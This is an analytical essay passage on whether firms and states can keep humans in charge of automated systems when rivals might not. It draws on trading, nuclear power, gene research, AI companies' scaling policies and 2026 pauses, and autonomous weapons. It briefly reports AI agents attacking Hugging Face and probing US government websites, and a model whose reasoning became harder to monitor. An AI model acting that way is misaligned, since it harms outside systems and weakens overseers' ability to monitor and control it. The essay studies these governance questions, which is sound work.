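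Far more people could break the limit in 2018 than in 1974, because cheap gene-editing tools had spread around the world. If 1,000 laboratories could have edited an embryo, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of deciding that it was justified, the chance of at least one going ahead would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This is known as the unilateralist's curse, and He Jiankui, who defended his work as a help to families, is a fairly good example of it.

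He Jiankui's breach did not set off a race, however. A laboratory that edits no embryos loses very little when another one does, so the scientists who condemned him had no pressing reason to copy him. A limit can survive a defection if the others are no worse off for keeping it.

### Trading: when a person is too slow to approve

Stock traders began handing decisions to computers long before AI agents existed, and did so under intense competition. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moves, traders can briefly profit by trading the other before its price catches up. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. The profit from each opportunity barely changed, so spending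 on speed affected who made the money but not how much was available.

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015) gives an example of that spending, a $300 million private investment in 2010 in a cable between Chicago and New York that saved about three thousandths of a second on a round trip. Once one firm had bought access, its rivals had to buy it too or lose the trades. Budish and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma and blame the design of the market. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so being faster by any amount wins. If an exchange instead collected orders and processed them together every tenth of a second, a tiny lead would be worth almost nothing.

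Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured the races using the London Stock Exchange's record of every message traders sent on 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. There was about one race a minute in a typical large company's shares. It usually lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and was worth around £2. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won more than four fifths of them. The researchers estimated that races were worth roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

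A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, long enough for 20,000 of these races to run one after another. A firm that wanted a human to approve each order could not compete in them. The only practical limit was an automatic check that blocked orders above a certain size or far from the market price. Even that check caused a slight delay, and brokers competed over that too. Some let their fastest customers send orders to the exchange under the broker's name without any check beforehand, an arrangement known as naked access. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that 38% of American share trading happened this way. A broker that insisted on checks risked losing its most active customers to one that didn't, so it was in much the same position as Alder.

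The brief stock market crash of 6 May 2010 showed the danger of leaving machines to react to one another. A fund manager set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures (contracts that track share prices) in proportion to the volume of trading, whatever the price. According to the official investigation, fast traders' programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly with one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The fall in the futures market stopped after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

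That November the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which it had proposed before the crash. The rule requires brokers to run automatic risk checks on every order before it reaches an exchange, and to keep those checks under their own control. It effectively banned naked access. Because it applied to all brokers at once, none of them lost customers by obeying it.

The rule did not prevent a costly failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight started using new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. The old code on that server did not register when orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, while trying to handle 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of its own and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure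 requiring a second technician to check the installation, and that nobody had acted on 97 automatic emails, sent before the market opened, that pointed to the fault. It fined Knight $12 million, far less than the firm lost trading. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure and still did not, so a firm's fear of losses can be a weak restraint when its managers underestimate the danger.

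Human approval has also failed in trading in a way that resembles Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader clicked through a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

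Before the law required it, many brokers voluntarily checked their customers' orders, but Aite's figure suggests that the practice was declining among the fastest traders, where it cost the most. A broader voluntary scheme for banks also failed. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The oil spill commission recounts that the SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market.

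The stock exchange IEX is a partial exception. It delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of speed, and some investors choose it for that reason. It has survived for more than a decade, but for most of that time it has handled only a few per cent of American share trading. A firm that adopts a voluntary limit can attract customers who value it without changing what the rest of the market does.

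### Ostrom's conditions for lasting rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared a pasture, forest or irrigation system for generations without ruining it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the shared alpine meadow as it could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the official who caught a cheat kept half the fine. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight conditions from cases like this. Five of them distinguish the four precedents most clearly.

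| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Gene research | Trading before the 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Yes, but most firms stayed outside | Yes, and every operator belonged | Roughly in 1974, but not by 2018 | Brokers were easy to identify but had no effective common limit |
| Costs that match benefits | Firms set their own targets | Operators paid per reactor and shared the public's trust | Everyone paused briefly | Careful brokers lost speed and customers |
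| Monitoring | Firms assessed themselves until 2005 | Peers visited every two years | Colleagues and journals might notice | Each broker watched its own customers |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Expulsion, which the association did not use in the first decade | Embarrassment, higher premiums, then the regulator | Embarrassment in 1977, prison in 2019 | Mostly the firm's own losses |
| Support from the authorities | Antitrust law limited what members could do to each other | The regulator could close a plant | NIH tied the rules to its grants | Weak until the SEC acted |

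The other three conditions are that members help write the rules, that they can settle disputes cheaply, and that large systems have several layers of organisation. Helping to write the rules is not enough, since the chemical companies wrote all of theirs.

Nuclear power meets the most conditions and has the best record, which fits Ostrom's theory, but four cases that also differ in other ways can't prove it. In the chemical industry, adding one missing condition, outside monitoring by auditors, made no measurable difference while the penalties stayed weak and the targets stayed vague. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King says that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks.

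Ostrom's villagers also expected their children to graze the same meadow, and none of them could take it over by cheating for one summer. Her conditions make cheating visible and unprofitable over time, so they do much less to deter a member who could gain a decisive advantage by cheating once.

### Where AI fits

Like chemical companies, AI companies share a reputation and write many of their own rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes self-regulation among AI providers as relying on reputation, contracts and peer pressure, without an independent body to certify compliance. Responsible Care was similar before 2005. King and Lenox could expose that programme's failure because the law made every large plant report its emissions. No comparable public record exists of how many decisions each company's AI systems make without approval, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

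Researchers are more hopeful about the nuclear precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that those who look to nuclear power for lessons on domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about building on proven methods. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a disaster like Three Mile Island at one AI company would damage the reputation of all of them. Frontier developers are also even fewer than nuclear operators were, so their chief executives could easily meet in private, as the nuclear executives did through INPO.

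But frontier developers compete for the same customers, which the utilities mostly didn't. They also have more secrets to protect from visiting peers, a problem that the oil spill commission thought could hamper an INPO for drilling companies. And AI models have changed far faster than reactors. Embedded evaluators might avoid part of the secrecy problem because they don't work for a rival, but they would still need an agency like the NRC to act on what they found. INPO would probably have had less influence at Peach Bottom if no agency had been able to close the plant.

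Frontier AI today is more like gene research in 1974, when a few laboratories could do the dangerous work and their leaders knew each other. As strong models spread, it may come to resemble gene research in 2018. But Berg's colleagues and He Jiankui could get credit for a discovery only by announcing it, while a developer that secretly lets AI run its research gains from the faster progress even if no one finds out. Its rivals also lose ground, which gives them a reason to follow that other geneticists did not have.

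Trading is the closest parallel to AI. A few firms compete on speed, waiting for human approval puts a firm at a greater disadvantage as the machines get faster, and cautious firms lose business to careless ones. Automatic checks replaced human ones, but became universal only when the law required every broker to use them. The SEC had two advantages that an AI regulator may lack. Every order had to go through a broker, so the SEC had an obvious place to require a check. A computer can also check instantly whether an order is too large, while an expert may need several days to judge whether an AI agent's next experiment is wise or dangerous.

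The prizes differ even more. A trading firm that wins a race earns about £2, and a minute later there is another race that its rivals may win. After Knight's collapse and the 2010 crash, the market reopened the next morning and regulators had time to learn from what had happened. If automating AI research gave one developer a decisive gain, its rivals and regulators might not have time to respond.

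## Have AI companies held back when rivals might not?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each put in writing what they might do if a less careful rival moved ahead. In 2026, each also slowed part of its work without waiting for its competitors. Most of these promises and pauses limit how fast a company builds or releases models, and only a few limit AI authority. But they are some of the best evidence of how an AI company treats a limit that could make it lose its lead.

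### Anthropic's promise, version by version

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, an idea it borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

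Anthropic's policy addressed other developers in two passages. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that even if rivals' models were already dangerous, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous too. The other passage said Anthropic might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. A commercial rival with weaker safeguards would hardly have counted as such an emergency.

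Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still committed the company to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place. But under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge that total risk and press the US government to regulate.

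Every developer can cite the risk from its rivals as a reason to relax its own safeguards. If six developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster, each can truthfully say that the other five cause most of it. If all six relax their safeguards for that reason and each doubles the risk it adds, the yearly risk rises from about 6% to about 12%.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, citing a collective-action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide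 measures alone.

Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all of its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, namely that a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a powerful state could not steal its models and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic expects to lead the industry here but does not guarantee that it will meet this standard.

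Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected to face the temptation later, not because a careless rival had already forced it to. It wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in the July version.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the rewrite, says that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is a fair description of the 2025 footnote but a generous one of the 2023 version, where the nearest equivalent was the clause about an imminent global catastrophe.

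In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the company's candour on balance, because it is better for a company to admit that it would not keep a commitment in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

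| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | It will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
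| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to delay if it is far ahead, or if it is sure that its rivals are careful. Neither promise applies if two rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, or merely secretive. Yet this is when waiting would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage and when a race would be most dangerous. By late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were close enough that the lead could change within weeks, so Anthropic probably did not meet the first condition.

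These are the promises of a player in a stag hunt, who will hold back if the others do. In the earlier example, Alder had to be at least 71% sure that Birch would hold back before restraint made sense. Anthropic does not give a number, but "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor is a demanding standard, and a rival can keep Anthropic from meeting it just by revealing little about itself.

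Anthropic may also be near the point where the promises start to matter. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was close to the doubling in this definition. But the estimate was uncertain, and Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with the fastest long stretch before AI contributed much. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out. Anthropic could therefore easily conclude, sincerely or not, that it has not reached the threshold.

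The policy has some checks on this discretion. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report behind the decision. Other decisions need approval only from the chief executive and one designated officer. Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in situations the table does not cover, though Anthropic could already do so and the policy does not require it.

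The policy's rules on AI authority itself mostly require disclosure. If Anthropic uses an internal model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", its next risk report has to cover that model. Anthropic could hand a whole research programme over to AI and still comply fully if it explained the risks and why it thought they were worth taking.

### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In it, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower, and to stop developing any model whose remaining risk was critical. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

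OpenAI attached more conditions to this exception than Anthropic did to its footnote. It would first confirm that the rival had changed the risk, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.

The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it sets no minimum level of safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI and a rival both start at 8. If the rival drops to 5, OpenAI may drop to 6. If the rival then drops to 3, OpenAI may drop to 4. Only the condition about overall risk could stop this decline, and OpenAI itself would judge that risk.

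OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, a considerable burden for a company short of computing power. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

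Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. So by early 2026, three leading developers had each published a safety policy that they could weaken in response to a less careful competitor.

### From a staff petition to a White House accord

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them signed. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it deliberately.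 The statement did not commit any of their employers to slowing down.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could help a good deal if developers are in a stag hunt, where each needs to know that the others would also rather hold back, but it would change little in a prisoner's dilemma.

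Gao's employer, OpenAI, soon became a partial counterexample. It halted some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By August it had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level for hacking ability.

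Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. According to *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company responded with stronger safeguards and released the model within days. Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, objected that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing, making the model harder to monitor. Marcus quoted another critic, Rob Wiblin, who accused OpenAI of giving up its best safety check to "stay competitive". A company can pause training its next models while competing as hard as ever with the one it has just finished.

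*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Siddiqui thought the rivals might be hard to persuade. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free machines to serve paying customers, so OpenAI may have had less to lose from one than it seemed.

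Amodei's first essay on pacing came out the same month. It divided his plan into steps that Anthropic could take alone and steps that needed rivals or governments. He committed unilaterally to only one step, admitting embedded evaluators. Common limits on the rate of progress were in the second group, partly because companies that agree among themselves to slow down may run into legal trouble. He also said that a pause in 2023 would not have been useful, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. An extra year or two now, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk.

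OpenAI again paused training of its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI set no date and named no outsider to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. It expected to have to pause again.

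President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. On 29 September he and six companies nevertheless signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of controls. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord spreads a form of supervision across the industry, but a company could presumably accept all of it and still train at full speed.

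### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Customers could still use its existing models.

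*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, which makes it more informative than OpenAI's pauses. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has new reasons to fear for itself, including lawsuits and angry officials, so its pause may be a case of what Oye called harmony, in which there is no real temptation to defect.

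Anthropic had its own reasons to wait, too. Better security protects its most valuable property from theft, including by competitors. Anthropic was also asking Congress for a speed limit on AI development, so it had an interest in showing that it could operate under one.

The second measure limits AI authority directly. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, describes it as a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. If Anthropic finished a new model every two months, the wait would keep its best model out of this work for a little under a quarter of the time. Older models could continue the work, so the wait would slow progress only slightly, as Gould and Bostock found.

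What people learn in the two weeks could be more valuable than the delay itself. A flaw that testers find on day ten cannot yet have affected the next model's training. But unless Anthropic decides otherwise, the wait ends after 14 days whatever the testers find, whereas an approval rule would at least require somebody to say yes first.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". How substantial it is depends on the company's speed relative to its rivals. Suppose a developer stops completely for six weeks and then progresses at the same speed as its nearest rival. It stays six weeks behind where it would have been until the rival slows down too. If it is 1.7 times as fast as the rival, it makes up the lost ground in under nine weeks. Anthropic stopped only one part of its work,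 so its loss should be smaller in either case.

During the same months, Anthropic also gave its AI more authority, such as through the August switch to automated approval in Claude Code. A company can evidently limit the pace of development while still removing people from everyday decisions.

### What the rivals did

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI published a proposal, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*. They argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and said OpenAI's own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. They proposed that all developers have to prove their safeguards before passing agreed thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. They left open where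 the first threshold should be and how a model would pass.

OpenAI also decided, without first asking rivals to do the same, to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. This is a small concession, because it gives rivals some idea of how fast OpenAI is progressing.

Google did not visibly slow down. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. So the first came out around the end of September, within days of OpenAI's second pause. Another, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in Artificial Analysis's rankings on 28 October, although only selected users could try it.

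| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Release |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI halts some frontier training | |
| Early September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again | |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | |
| 28 October | | Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| By 18 November | | Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra |
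| 18 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its delay and the 14-day wait | |

A large model takes months to train and test, so Google must have started work on most of these models before OpenAI's September pause. It might have released them on the same days if nobody had paused, so these dates do not show that Google took advantage of its rivals' restraint. The two companies that did pause also kept releasing models, and on 18 November Artificial Analysis ranked both of their newest ones above Neon. Their success that month does not prove that pausing is harmless, because they too may have started work on those models before pausing.

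The effects of Anthropic's delay will take even longer to appear. By 5 December the public had known about it for five days. Anthropic's customers would not have received the delayed model for months anyway, and the first sign that the delay has hurt the company may be a gap in its releases in 2027. Rivals would also need time to respond, whether by matching the delay or by moving staff and computing power to exploit it, and a rival that chose to exploit it might prefer not to announce that.

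Nobody could pick out the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay from stock prices, because many other things were moving them and the delay involved only one company, whose current products stayed on sale. The Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, more than three weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' success in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. On 4 December, after another drop, the index stood only about 0.5% below its level of 5 November.

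Even a clear result would be hard to generalise. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within about two months of each other, so neither was holding back entirely alone. If Anthropic keeps its place through 2027, it may be because restraint does little competitive harm, because its closest rival also slowed down, or because its research was going unusually well.

### Does good practice spread?

Amodei thinks a company can pull its rivals towards safety by going first, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in adopting it. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

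This would give a developer a selfish reason to restrain itself, so the size of the effect matters. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a firm that delegated alone got 3. Suppose it also loses staff and customers worth *h* to the firm that restrains. If *h* is above 3, neither firm gains by delegating first, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If *h* is above 5, restraint becomes the dominant strategy. Amodei believes these effects are very strong, but his evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

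Some practices have spread. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. Hiring cannot fully explain this spread, since the British and South Korean governments organised the summit and asked for the promises.

Companies can copy each other's exceptions as easily as each other's promises. Within three years, the published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI had both gone from firm limits to limits the company could loosen if a rival was careless. Nothing proves that either company copied the other, and both may have noticed the same problem. But if rivals imitate Anthropic as readily as Amodei believes, it is hard to dismiss GovAI's fear that they will also imitate Anthropic's retreat from firm limits.

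Anthropic's commitment to learn from competitors suggests which practices are most likely to spread between companies. The commitment, shown in the third row of the table above, covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, and does not oblige it to delay. A company will readily copy a better test or a cheaper filter, but it has much less reason to copy a pause, because the main risk of pausing is that competitors will advance in the meantime.

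Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, because its rivals watch it most closely, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A developer can therefore justify almost any acceleration as a way to gain influence over safety. In his second essay he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also writes that Anthropic must not let authoritarian states build AI first, which limits how much of its lead it could give up.

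Sceptics can reply that such steps require little sacrifice, are easy to reverse and benefit the company that takes them. The first objection applies more to the 14-day wait than to OpenAI's monitoring or the transfer of 100 skilled engineers. The second is largely true. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026, and both companies decide for themselves when to end a pause. Some flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which safeguards work, but it also allows companies to drop their promises when competition increases.

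The charge of self-interest is less damaging than it sounds, because voluntary limits have to be self-enforcing. A limit that helps a company recruit, avoid lawsuits or protect its secrets has a better chance of lasting than one that rests on conscience alone. But it may not last if the company's interests change. In the earlier example, Birch broke its agreement if one round of cheating gave it more than a 32% chance of winning outright. If it also lost staff and customers worth 4 in that round, the threshold would rise only to about 34%. If Birch cheated in secret, job applicants would have no reason to go elsewhere.

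## Can militaries and states keep humans in charge if a rival does not?

Limiting AI authority when a rival does not is riskier for a state than for a company, because the state may lose a war rather than customers. States therefore tend to plan around what a rival could do rather than what it intends, since a rival's intentions can change with its next leader.

Norland and Sudland are hypothetical neighbours that both require an operator to approve every drone strike. Sudland fears an invasion, so it buys drones that can attack without approval. Norland cannot be sure that Sudland only means to defend itself, so it buys some too. Sudland now faces a more dangerous neighbour, although neither country wanted a war. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer in a way that makes another less safe, and the other's response then threatens the first.

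Jervis argued that the security dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Autonomous weapons make the second condition hard to meet. Software that finds tanks works as well in an invasion as in a defence, and an army can add it to drones it already owns without anyone outside noticing. Whether autonomous weapons make defending easier depends on the weapon. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles mostly helps the defender, while a cheap attack drone can help either side.

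### Speed and jamming

Some attacks are too fast for a person to approve each defensive shot. An anti-ship missile flying just above the sea at 850 metres a second may come over the horizon 30 km from its target and arrive about 35 seconds later. Navies accepted this long ago. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself once the crew has switched it on.

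Large numbers of incoming weapons cause the same problem at lower speeds. If twenty drones reach a base within one minute and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, the operator can approve only six shots. The base could hire more operators, but an attacker can probably add drones more cheaply.

Jamming gives armies a different reason to delegate. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio and receive steering commands back. An enemy can jam those signals, and often does in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and the jammer is close. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cable adds weight and limits where the drone can fly. The alternative is to let software finish the attack.

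The harm jamming does to an army that keeps humans in charge depends on how the army words that limit. If a person must approve the strike at the moment of impact, the army cannot use any drone that has lost its signal. If a person only has to choose the target beforehand, the army can still use most of those drones.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that refused this technology would need about five times as many drones to do the same damage.

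In most of these attacks, a pilot picks the target on a screen and the software steers the drone onto it. The software has much less authority than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, and the more authority a report attributes to it, the weaker the evidence.

| What the drones do | Who chooses the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a chosen target after losing their signal | The pilot | Strong: several companies sell the software, and soldiers have described using it |
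| Divide up an attack among themselves | A person approves the strike, and the drones settle the order and timing | Good: the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had done this more than 100 times |
| Search an area and attack what they find | The software | Mostly claims: a Ukrainian maker, Saker, said in 2023 that its drones had done so, and Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could |

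A manufacturer may exaggerate a drone's autonomy to sell it, and an intelligence agency may do so to make its enemy look reckless. A captured drone's computer may be powerful enough to choose a target, but that doesn't prove that anyone let it. These reports are also at least a year old, and the technology has probably advanced since.

Much of the known military gain has therefore come from delegating tasks while a person still chooses the target. An army could agree to keep that choice with a person and still get most of the benefit. But a drone that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it can also search for one, so the step to letting it choose targets is short. A commander whose drones lose contact ten kilometres from the front has a good reason to let them choose their own targets.

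A person's approval may also give them little control over a decision. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is right, the program had much of the real authority over strikes that people formally approved.

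### What American policy requires

American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what level is appropriate. A commander could satisfy this requirement by deciding carefully where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

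The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before the department formally develops it and again before it goes into service. They consider factors such as testing, the risk of failure and compliance with the laws of war. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Some weapons don't need the review. One exemption covers supervised weapons, like the Phalanx, that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Another covers drones that attack only what an operator has selected. A drone in this group must not choose a new target if it loses contact, as happens when it is jammed. The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations.

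The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, just as Anthropic can rewrite its scaling policy. The directive may still restrain the department, because officials who approve a weapon can be blamed for it later. But a rival state could not easily tell how strictly those officials had applied the directive.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. A United Nations transcript records that an expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do next.

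Members of the UN arms conference told an expert group to draft an agreement on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed negotiating a binding treaty, which required the consent of all 128 members. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

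The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because a text gives governments something definite to accept or refuse, but by 2029 armies may have built their forces around weapons the text would restrict.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* says a large majority of governments want stronger rules. JURIST describes the 98 states as either supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. They could sign a treaty among themselves, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997 after a similar deadlock. The landmine treaty changed what many countries did, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

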